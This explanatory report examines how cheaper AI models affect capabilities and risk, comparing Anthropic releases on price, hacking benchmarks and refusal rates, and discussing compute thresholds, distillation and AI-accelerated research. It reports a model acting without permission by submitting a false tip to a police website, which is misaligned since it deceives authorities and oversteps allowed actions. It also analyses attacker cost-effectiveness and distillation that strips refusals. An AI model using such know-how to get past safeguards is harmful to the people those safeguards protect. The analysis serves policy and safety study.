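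Anthropic also uses safeguards that leave the ability in the model but restrict what customers can do with it. SecurityWeek reports that Opus 5 blocks requests to generate working attacks, test a network by trying to break in, or scan compiled programs for flaws. Customers can still ask it to write and repair ordinary software.

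## Released models: cheap versions compared with their predecessors and larger siblings

The company with the tax model could also leave the engineering to an AI developer and switch to that developer's next cheap model. Large developers sell models in several sizes at once and keep replacing them. These models' prices and test results show how abilities and dangers have changed as models have become cheaper.

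Anthropic's models are useful for this comparison because the company publishes safety tests along with its prices. Its cheapest current model is Haiku, followed by Sonnet, Opus and Fable. Mythos is the same model as Fable but is available only to customers Anthropic has vetted.

### Claude Haiku 5.5 and the model it replaced

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 on October 7, 2026, almost a year after Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026), the new model costs about 75% less to run and does far better on tests of office work. The table below combines those results with prices and speed ratings from Anthropic's developer page, *Claude Haiku 5.5*. The older model's price comes from Willison's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026), the computer use and programming scores from Aleinikov's *Claude Haiku 5.5 vs Sonnet 5.5 vs Opus 5.5* (2026), and the cyberattack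 results from Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026).

| | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens read / written | $1 / $5 | $0.10 / $0.50 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $2 / $10 |
| Anthropic's speed rating | – | Fastest | Fast |
| Professional work (GDPval-AA) | 735 | 1620 | 1840 |
| Other office work (AA-Briefcase) | 614 | 1578 | 1824 |
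| Using a computer desktop (OSWorld 2.1) | – | 72.4% | 83.9% |
| Programming as an agent (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 0.0% | 39.2% | 70.6% |
| Multi-stage cyberattacks | – | 3.3% | 46.1% |

GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings, as in chess, so scores should be compared by their difference, not their ratio. On the usual Elo scale, a judge would prefer Haiku 5.5's work to Haiku 4.5's more than 99% of the time and to Sonnet 5.5's about 22% of the time.

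Haiku 5.5 is both cheaper and more general than its predecessor, since it improved at office work and at a kind of programming where the older model solved nothing. Anthropic's sales page for the model, *Claude Haiku 5.5*, also describes it as a significant step up in coding, using tools, operating computers and working as an agent.

The improvement was uneven, though. Haiku 5.5's score is 86% of Sonnet 5.5's on the desktop test, 56% on the programming test and only 7% on the cyberattack test. Aleinikov warns developers against treating Haiku as a cheap Sonnet, and recommends it for narrow jobs such as extracting data or carrying out one part of a larger model's plan.

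### How much cheaper Haiku 5.5 really is

The price per token fell by 90%, but the same text now counts as more tokens. Anthropic puts the increase at about 30%, while Willison measured about 25% on one long prompt. With 30% more tokens, the same work costs 87% less.

Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token for prompts above 100,000 tokens, at $0.50 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written. That is half Haiku 4.5's price per token, so with the change in how tokens are counted, a long prompt costs only 35% less than before. If about a quarter of customers' spending on Haiku 4.5 was for long prompts, the average saving would be close to the 75% that Anthropic reports. Longer answers or other factors could also explain the difference.

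Customers can also choose how much effort the model puts into an answer, which they could not do with earlier Haiku models. Willison asked for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle at several settings. The drawing took seven seconds and cost about a tenth of a cent at the lowest setting. At the highest, the model wrote nearly 68,000 tokens over five minutes, and the drawing cost 3.4 cents, about 36 times as much. A benchmark score is therefore little guide to a cheap model's value unless it is reported with the effort setting or, better still, the cost of the whole test.

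Customers have seen some of the speed gains in their own tests. An engineer at Asana, which makes project management software, told Pogorelec's publication that agents finished tasks in over 30% less time than with the company's current model. Each turn ran up to 2.5 times as fast. Time spent waiting for other software could explain why whole tasks sped up less than individual turns.

### Whether Haiku 5.5 is better at hacking

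Pogorelec reports that Haiku 5.5 is better than its predecessor at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a system. Anthropic measured these abilities with the model's cyber safeguards switched off.

The detailed results mostly concern attacks and compare Haiku 5.5 with larger models, so they are better evidence of how far it trails those models than of how much it has gained since Haiku 4.5. On the ExploitGym test, it beat Claude Sonnet 5, an earlier mid-priced model, but scored well below the other models in the 5.5 family. In the multi-stage test, a pre-release version completed 3.3% of the challenges, compared with 67.6% for Opus 5.5.

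Another test used known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Haiku 5.5 made V8 run code of the attacker's choosing in four of 410 attempts, or about 1%. Even that rate matters in a model this cheap, because success is easy to check. If every flaw were equally hard, someone would need about 70 attempts for an even chance of success. But if all four successes came from one easy flaw, extra attempts would not help against the others.

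Haiku 5.5 seems to be the better of the two Haiku models at hacking, but it is still weak at it, particularly when an attack has many steps.

The model's propensities mostly improved. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of malicious requests, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5. When operating a computer, it refused 82.6%, up from 58.9% and higher than both Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. It also refused fewer harmless requests than Haiku 4.5, so it had not just become more cautious in general. But it did worse than Haiku 4.5 in long conversations about weapons when testers left out the standing instructions that normally come with the model.

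A higher refusal rate may not make up for a lower price. If $100 paid for 1,000 malicious coding requests to Haiku 4.5, the model would have carried out about 334 of them at the refusal rate in Anthropic's test. If Haiku 5.5 costs a quarter as much, the same $100 pays for 4,000 requests, of which the model carries out about 628. The real number could be higher, because a refusal is shorter and cheaper than a finished task, so most of the money goes on the requests that succeed.

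This leaves out the protections Anthropic adds in ordinary use, such as automatic monitoring. Haiku 5.5 has stricter cyber safeguards than Haiku 4.5 but looser ones than Sonnet 5.5. Its safeguards block users from testing a network by trying to break in. Anthropic seems to have concluded that the cheapest model it sells now needs some of the protection it used to give only to larger models.

### Safety ratings of small models

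A year earlier, Anthropic had judged that its small model needed less protection than its larger ones. At the time, it assigned each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), with higher levels requiring stricter safeguards against catastrophic misuse. The news article *Anthropic Unveils Claude Haiku 4.5* reports that Haiku 4.5 was rated ASL-2. Its larger sibling, Sonnet 4.5, was rated ASL-3.

Such a rating applies to one model at one time and may not hold for the next model at the same price. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5, for example, described it as significantly less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, so Sonnet 5 received safeguards similar to those on two older Opus models. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sonnet 5.5, the successor to Sonnet 5, was the first Sonnet to ship with the cyber limits that Anthropic had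 kept for its best models. Sonnet 5.5 also beat Anthropic's flagship on a test of agentic programming.

Sonnet 5.5 was also the first Sonnet with safeguards against distillation, which is the training of one model on another's answers. Cheap answers are especially convenient as training data, and a model's price does not limit what a rival can learn from them. A developer that sells a strong model cheaply may therefore help others build one, unless it can stop them from collecting the answers.

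Small models have been catching up with larger, older ones for several generations. Anthropic says Haiku 3.5 surpassed Opus 3, the largest model of the previous generation, on many benchmarks. Haiku 4.5 matched Sonnet 4 at coding, and Haiku 5.5 has beaten Sonnet 5 on a test of hacking. If this continues, a regulator who exempts small or cheap models from testing will eventually exempt one with abilities for which earlier models had to be tested.

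A low rating also doesn't mean that a model always behaves well. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 4.5 described it as substantially better aligned than its predecessor, or less prone to unwanted behavior. Yet in July 2026 Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), along with other unintended actions its models had taken on real websites.

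The tip needed no advanced ability, only access to the internet and a tendency to act without permission. A safety level based on catastrophic misuse would not have predicted it. Such incidents may also become more common as models get cheaper, even if the models behave no worse, because people use them more. If a model did something like this once in every million tasks, a company running 100,000 tasks a day would expect one incident every ten days. If lower prices led it to run a million tasks a day, it would expect one every day.

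### Opus 5.5 and the model it caught up with

Haiku 5.5 is still much weaker than the best models, but Claude Opus 5.5 shows how quickly a cheaper model can reach their level.

For a short time, Anthropic sold a model that was good at ordinary work but deliberately weaker at some dangerous tasks. Opus 5, released in July 2026, was faster than Fable 5 and cost half as much. Anthropic presented it as equally good or better on many practical tasks. But thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* explains that the model was weaker at cyberattacks and at tasks related to biological weapons, partly because Anthropic had avoided the relevant training.

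Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1. Their system card reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost every cyber test, so the gap was still there. Opus 5.5, which cost much less than Fable 5.1, closed it three weeks later.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Price per million tokens read / written | Cyber ability in Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | July 24 | $5 / $25 | Far below Mythos 5.1 on almost every test |
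| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | $10 / $50 (Fable) | The strongest that Anthropic had released |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22 | $4 / $20 | At least equal to Mythos 5.1 on every test |

Opus 5.5's list price was 60% below Fable 5.1's. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model performs as well as Fable 5.1 on most work and costs 40% less than Opus 5 on typical work. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, notes that part of this saving came from the 20% cut in the price per token and the rest from the model using fewer tokens per task.

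If the price of all tokens had fallen by the same percentage, a 40% saving would imply that Opus 5.5 used 25% fewer tokens. But Anthropic also cut the price by 60% for rereading text that the model has already processed. Agents reread the same material many times in a long task, so Opus 5.5 may have reduced token use by less than 25%.

Opus 5.5 was Anthropic's first release after Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. It was a large gain in efficiency, but it also offered the strongest hacking ability in the company's range to customers without special approval. Previously, they could get that ability only through Fable 5.1, which cost two and a half times as much and had safeguards.

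Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 were close but not identical on other dangers. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 could help with making known chemical and biological weapons but not new ones. Opus 5.5 shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 out of the higher category. It was equal to or slightly better than Mythos 5.1 at AI research. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training was slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 at planning and running a simulated covert influence campaign, but better than Opus 5.

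Tests of Opus 5.5's propensities gave mixed results. It had the best results of any model on Anthropic's automated audit of behavior, which tests a model in about 2,000 simulated situations. It was also much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to undo. But in separate tests of programming and computer use, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. It also helped most often with legitimate security work, so both results may come from the same willingness to help.

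Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1 and temporarily widened its safety margin against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A wider margin also blocks more harmless requests, so guarding against the extra danger made the model less useful to customers. The company said it was working to reduce these false alarms.

### What these releases can and cannot explain

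None of this shows that lower costs made the models more dangerous. Haiku 5.5 is a new model, not Haiku 4.5 running on better machines. Its training data extend to June 2026, it divides text into tokens differently, and it can vary how long it reasons. Anthropic also had nearly a year between the two models to improve its data and training methods. Any of these changes could have made the model better at programming or hacking, and Anthropic could probably have made many of them without lowering the price.

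Prices also depend on how much profit a company is willing to accept. Haiku 4.5 cost ten times as much as GPT-6 Luna, the small model OpenAI released in September 2026. Willison points out that Haiku 5.5 costs exactly the same as Luna for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Anthropic may have made its model ten times cheaper to run, or it may have accepted a smaller profit to keep its customers. Only the first would be an efficiency gain, and customers can't tell from the price which happened.

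A price cut for Sonnet 5.5 is a much clearer example of a change that, like fast mode, affected access but not capability. On the day it released Haiku 5.5, Anthropic halved what it charges for Sonnet 5.5 to reread text it has already processed. This made most work by agents about 20% cheaper, so customers could get about 25% more work for the same money. Anthropic announced no change to the model itself.

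Changes like this attract less attention than a new model, so a list of major releases exaggerates how often lower prices and new abilities go together. But major releases also bring the largest savings. Customers who want a 75% price cut usually have to take the new model, with whatever else its developer has added.

Other models besides Opus 5 also seem to have gained hacking skill partly through general improvement. Anthropic did not optimize Sonnet 5 for cyber tasks and thought that any skill it had at them probably came from its general abilities. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Claude Mythos Preview, to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, which had no active defenses. The institute thinks that such abilities increasingly appear as a by-product of models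 getting better at programming and working independently.

If that is right, the most important thing to know about a cheap new model is how much its general programming ability has improved. Haiku 5.5 went from 0% to 39.2% on the programming test, so some improvement in hacking was to be expected. Leaving out certain training, as Anthropic did with Opus 5, may weaken the link between programming and hacking ability without eliminating it.

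### How quickly the price of the same work falls

New models usually change both price and quality, so it helps to track the lowest price for a fixed level of quality. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* reports that the model, released in October 2025, matched the coding performance of the five-month-old Sonnet 4 at a third of the cost and more than twice the speed. If prices kept falling at that rate for a year, the same work would cost about one fourteenth as much.

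Haiku 5.5, a more recent example, does better work than Haiku 4.5 for about a quarter of the cost, so the price of Haiku 4.5's level of performance fell at least fourfold in a year. For short prompts, the drop was closer to eightfold. The true decline may have been larger, because a model weaker than Haiku 5.5 might match Haiku 4.5 at an even lower cost.

Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Fable 5.1 at a 60% lower price, but that rate of decline shouldn't be projected over a year. Companies release models in bursts, and the timing can have little to do with the pace of research. A price drop that looks sudden may also reflect the larger model's high initial price.

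The price of a given level of performance also falls much faster for some tasks than for others. Comparing the cost per success of Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 shows this. That cost is the cost of an attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed, and the comparison assumes both models use the same number of tokens per attempt. Haiku's price per token is a twentieth of Sonnet's for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and a quarter of Sonnet's for longer ones.

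| Task | Haiku's cost per success, short prompts | Haiku's cost per success, long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Using a computer desktop | 17 times cheaper than Sonnet | 3.5 times cheaper |
| Programming as an agent | 11 times cheaper | 2.2 times cheaper |
| Multi-stage cyberattacks | 1.4 times cheaper | 3.5 times more expensive |

Haiku is good value for routine computer work. For complex attacks, which often involve long prompts, an attacker would probably do better to pay for Sonnet, if they could overcome its safeguards. The table understates Sonnet's advantage on hard tasks, because Sonnet may complete some challenges that Haiku would almost never complete, however many attempts it made.

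This is somewhat encouraging, because the cheaper model in this pair can do a lot of useful work but has little of the most worrying ability. The gap may not last, however. On Anthropic's programming test, the previous Haiku completed none of the tasks, and a year later its successor could do more than a third of them at a fraction of the old cost per token.

Meta's models show a similar trade-off between price and quality. In *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis gave the low-cost Muse Ember 36 points on its Intelligence Index, 18% fewer than the larger Muse Wonder's 44. Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task.

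An average over many tests can hide large differences between them, as Haiku 5.5's results show. Ember might do almost as well as Wonder at everyday questions but much worse at long programming tasks, and a reader could not tell from the index alone. The index also doesn't show whether the eight-point gap comes partly from the abilities that matter most for safety. Finding out would require running the same dangerous-capability tests on both models.

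## Economic models and policy proposals: allowing efficiency while holding generality fixed

Developers decide how much of an efficiency gain to pass on as lower prices and how much to use for building stronger models. A government that wanted the lower prices without the stronger models would have to make that choice for them, and it would need something to measure. Economic models of AI development help show how efficiency gains lead to new abilities across the industry.

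### Who gains when training becomes cheaper

In 2017, it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that could label photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modeled what falling costs do for developers with different budgets. In their model, a developer's spending *i* determines its AI model's performance *p*:

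*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

The function *f*ₕ converts dollars into computing operations and rises as chips improve. The function *f*ₐ converts operations into performance and rises as algorithms improve.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that every developer can reach a higher level each year on the same budget. The hypothetical example below assumes that a dollar buys four times as much training each year.

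| Cost of training a model that can | Now | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years | In 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find simple flaws in software | $64 million | $16 million | $4 million | $1 million | $250,000 |
| Break into a company network alone | $1,024 million | $256 million | $64 million | $16 million | $4 million |

In this example, a leading developer that spends $64 million on each model can build the flaw finder now and the network attacker in two years. A smaller firm that spends $4 million per model can build each one two years later. Both developers gain a new dangerous ability without increasing their spending, so a freeze on training budgets would not stop abilities from growing.

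In reality, leading developers also spend more each year. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. If the leading developer in the example quadrupled its budget every year, it could build the network attacker in one year instead of two. The smaller firm would still need four years, so the leader's head start would grow from two years to three.

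In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call this head start a critical period, in which governments and the leading developer can prepare defenses before others gain the same ability. Preparation works only if the ability can be defended against. A strong model might find and repair the flaws that a weaker one would exploit, but even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a worse one.

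The leader's advantage shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer has little room to improve, and other developers catch up.

### Whether cheap models catch up

Neil Thompson's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects something like a ceiling for language models in general. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compared a leading model with a "meek" one whose developer never spends more than $1,000 on training. They used a scaling law for loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text:

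*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here *C* is effective compute, meaning training operations adjusted for better algorithms. Both developers benefit from algorithms that improve 2.8-fold a year and chips that improve 1.4-fold, so the meek model's effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year. The leader also increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. If both start with $1,000 and 10²⁰ operations, the formula gives these losses:

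| Years from start | Meek model | Leading model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

The gap is widest after a little over three years and then narrows, because the leader is approaching the limit of 1.7 while the meek model is still improving. The timing depends on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, Gundlach and colleagues put the peak at about ten years.

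The later rows are hard to believe because they assume that the leader's spending keeps growing 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the leader would be spending about $340 million on training after ten years and more than $100 trillion after 20, roughly what the whole world economy produces in a year. If the leader's spending stopped growing earlier, the meek model would catch up sooner.

People who only want to run a model may catch up faster than people who want to train one. By the slowest estimate considered, the price of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year, so a fixed budget soon pays for a much larger model. On one broad knowledge test, the best models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens converged on the best models at any price. The data for models of a fixed size were inconclusive and suggested, if anything, a constant or widening gap.

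A small gap in loss can also accompany a large gap in what models can do. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up from the same group, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) proved that the gap between the two kinds of model eventually closes on any measure with a maximum, such as a test scored from 0 to 100. On measures without a maximum, the gap generally closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

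The same two models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. The formula for long tasks given earlier, which assumes independent steps, shows how:

| | Meek model | Leading model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per step, this year | 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 points |
| Accuracy per step, some years later | 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.09 points |
| Longest task with an even chance of success, this year | 69 steps | 693 steps | 624 steps |
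| Longest task with an even chance of success, some years later | 693 steps | 6,931 steps | 6,238 steps |

Which measure matters depends on the danger. Guiding a novice through a key step in making a weapon is a fixed task, so once cheap models can do it, the best models' extra ability adds little to the harm. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that limiting a rival's computing power only delays such abilities. There is no obvious limit to how well a model could attack many networks at once while defenders respond, so the best models might keep their advantage there. In a talk, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Thompson said that cheap, capable models would give better tools to both developing countries and cybercriminals.

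### Why a fixed compute limit weakens

Many rules for advanced AI apply above a certain amount of training compute. The European Union has used a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and the United States one of 10²⁶. If algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year, they become about 22 times as efficient in three years. A developer could then use 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold, to train a model that would have needed about 2.2 × 10²⁶ three years earlier, which is above the American threshold.

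To hold ability constant, a regulator would have to lower a limit of 10²⁵ operations to about 4.5 × 10²³ over those three years. It would have more developers to watch as the limit fell. At the price Gundlach and colleagues assumed, 10²⁵ operations cost about $100 million. With better chips and algorithms, an equally good model would cost about $1.7 million after three years and less than $30,000 after six.

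These figures may exaggerate the problem for runs that stay the same size. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help large runs much more than small ones. Developers also keep some of their best methods secret, which slows the spread of those methods but doesn't limit the leading developers who found them.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The count covers pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations for training, and a teacher model with 150 billion weights generates 10 trillion tokens of the training text. At two operations per weight per token, generating the text takes another 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the new model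 exceeds the threshold even though its own training did not. Without this rule, a developer could shift much of the computation to the teacher and leave it out of the count.

Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Smaller modifications can still have large effects. In the distillation experiments, lessons in mathematics made a 14-billion-weight model 17 points better at programming. If the average lesson had 10,000 tokens, that training took about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, a tiny fraction of the original training.

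The Act allows for some of these problems, since the Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and chips improve and can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. But the threshold doesn't count the compute customers use when they run the model. As the comparison of science scores showed, a model with a tenth of the training compute can sometimes make up the difference by writing more tokens.

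### How outsiders copy abilities

A developer can also save on training by copying someone else's model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, mostly about programming and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during this period, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

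Copying on this scale takes very little compute. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens, the three companies collected about 33 billion tokens. Training a 100-billion-weight model on them once would take about 2 × 10²² operations, or 1/500 of the European threshold. The copier still needs a capable model to start with, but the company that built the teacher pays much of the cost of discovering good answers.

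*Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, distinguishes adversarial distillation from the authorized distillation that companies use to make cheaper versions of their own models. In the adversarial kind, outsiders often try to extract a model's reasoning, for example by asking it to explain in detail how it would grade an answer. They can also choose which abilities to copy, so someone who asks only for programming help can train a student model that learns the original's programming skill but few, if any, of its refusals.

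Anthropic similarly thinks such copies are unlikely to keep its safeguards, though it published no tests of them. Monitoring and account bans can't carry over, because they are part of Anthropic's service, not Claude's answers. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping the copying, and it used the case to argue for stricter chip export controls.

Copiers are hard to block because a single request can look like ordinary work. Anthropic looks for signs such as coordinated accounts sending the same kind of prompt tens of thousands of times. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that companies have had mixed success in detecting misuse, partly because stricter checks make a product harder to use. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July that technology could help solve the problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*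 (2026). By then, US officials had threatened Chinese companies with sanctions.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Efficiency can also lead to danger inside the company that achieves it, because a cheaper, faster and more reliable model can do more of the research that produces the next model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that this has begun. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

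*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees. The researchers tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. But the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how they analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4-fold when they included other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a similar range of about 1.3 to 3. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same.

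Outsiders can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the rate of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' work. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods, and Anthropic has called the latter "compute multipliers". If each used to contribute half of progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must contribute three times as much as before to double the total. Finding those methods takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute stays the same, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labor.

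Cotra estimated a range of four to nine times, and suggested the figure might now be around ten because the easiest improvements have been found. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. These rough estimates are consistent with each other.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objected that a company with faster researchers has good reason to give them more computers for experiments. In Tadepalli's formula, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI quadruples the effective amount of labor, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast, or four times as fast if the company also quadruples the compute it uses for experiments. After allowing for growth in this compute, Tadepalli attributed less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI.

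The disagreement matters for policy. If experiments are a large part of the explanation, a government could slow AI research by limiting the compute that companies use for them, without restricting customers' use. If AI labor is nearly all of the explanation, any strong model that a company runs internally can speed up the next one.

The compute multipliers are themselves efficiency gains. A method that halves the compute needed to train today's model also lets the company train a better model with the same amount of compute, and that better model may find the next method sooner. Of the efficiency gains discussed so far, reductions in training compute are therefore the hardest to separate from new abilities.

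Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier pace. According to Cotra, the company said in an early November securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Based on METR's report, Cotra thought the company had probably met it already. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns an earlier warning threshold. METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed that earlier threshold already.

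### Banning AI research and allowing specialists

If the main danger is AI that improves AI, a rule could ban that and little else, as Beren Millidge proposed in September 2026. His ban would cover using AI for AI research, chip design and related programming, as well as training that teaches broad, long-term strategic skills. Developers could still build specialist models for biology, mathematics, materials and other fields, and people could still use coding assistants to write ordinary applications.

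The proposal depends on the claim that progress comes field by field. Leading companies now spend heavily on material that teaches models to program and do research for long periods. Millidge expects that if a government banned the part aimed at AI research, the money and computers would move to other fields, and science might even speed up for a while.

Millidge expects a 10- to 100-fold gain from a biology specialist. This could be the case if, for example, biology now takes up between 1% and 10% of a general model's training, since giving biology the whole budget would then provide 10 to 100 times as much compute for it. Algorithmic progress alone, at 2.8-fold a year, would take about two to four and a half years to produce the same gain. But the real gain from specializing could be much smaller, because the developer would also need far more good biology data, and some of a model's knowledge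 of biology depends on mathematics, programming and ordinary language.

Under Millidge's proposal, AI companies could remain very profitable by selling specialist systems, so they would have less reason to break the rule than under a complete stop. But a ban on building large data centers would be easier to enforce, as Millidge concedes, because the buildings are hard to hide. Under the narrower rule, inspectors would have to keep checking which data and exercises go into every large training run.

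Companies and inspectors would also argue about borderline cases. A company might claim, perhaps correctly, that exercises in machine learning help its biology model analyze experiments. If inspectors accepted enough such claims, the company could still end up with a model that was good at AI research.

The experiments covered earlier give mixed support for the idea that skills stay separate. Developers can filter out knowledge about a field such as virology with little loss elsewhere. But training in mathematics sometimes substantially improved programming, and the effect was strongest in capable models. Programming is also a large part of AI research, so a coding assistant for ordinary applications may be the hardest system to keep within the permitted limits.

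Millidge accepts that someone might misuse a specialist biology model to design viruses, but regards this as a familiar kind of risk that existing laws and institutions could probably handle. That judgment is more about society than about AI. Someone who worries mainly about engineered diseases would not find the rule much safer, since it would encourage companies to build the systems that could help most in creating them.

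### What happens to efficiency gains during a pause

Critics of a pause worry about an overhang, a stock of unused computing power and methods that companies could turn into much stronger models as soon as the pause ended. Suppose a government stops all large training runs for three years. If the compute available for the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, as it did between 2010 and 2022, it would be 125 times as large by the end. Algorithms would also have improved 22-fold, so the first new run could have about 2,700 times the effective compute of the last one before the pause.

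Unlike a complete stop, a cap on the size of training runs would let developers keep training, so they would use the 22-fold improvement in algorithms as it arrived. Only the 125-fold growth in computing power would build up unused. The jump when the cap ended would be smaller, but more progress would happen before then.

Both figures are upper limits because companies would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use for training, although they might want them for serving customers. Developers also couldn't practice large runs during the pause, and a developer would probably do a run of 10²⁸ operations better if it had done one of 10²⁷ the year before.

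Some critics go further and argue that a cap would lead to efficiency gains nobody would otherwise have found. As long as companies expect much more compute every year, their researchers look for ways to use it. Researchers who knew they would get no more compute might look for fundamentally better methods, and some of these might also work at larger scale after the cap ended.

The usual reply is that developers already want these methods. A company that could train the same model with half the compute would save a lot of money or build a better model, so it has no reason to wait for a cap. It is also unclear why a cap would lead companies to find methods that work especially well at large scale, since they already look for such methods and a cap would remove the need for them.

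This reply is convincing for methods that companies know how to look for and can test cheaply. It is weaker for radical ideas that probably won't work, which a company may neglect while it has easier ways to improve. METR's finding also changes the argument. During a pause, a company could use its idle training computers to run AI systems as researchers, which might find new methods faster than its human staff did. A pause that allows this could build up a large overhang even if the reply was right about the past.

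An overhang is dangerous mainly if the rule ends suddenly or someone evades it. A government could reduce the jump by raising the limit in small steps and requiring tests at each step. It could also limit AI research and the purchase of new chips during the pause, but it would then give up some of the efficiency gains it had hoped to allow.

### What a rule would have to measure

Compute is the easiest thing to measure, since large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, and an inspector can count operations before a model is finished. But a compute limit applies equally to a tax model and a hacking model, and it misses small specialized models. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold needed only about 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth as many as GPT-3, and similar systems could one day help someone make a biological weapon. A limit low enough to cover such systems would also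 cover thousands of harmless projects.

Regulators might do better to target the compute a company uses for research than the size of any one training run, if Tadepalli is right about the importance of research compute. But a company could describe an experiment as customer service or safety work. The same chips can do all three, so inspectors would need to see which programs the chips were running.

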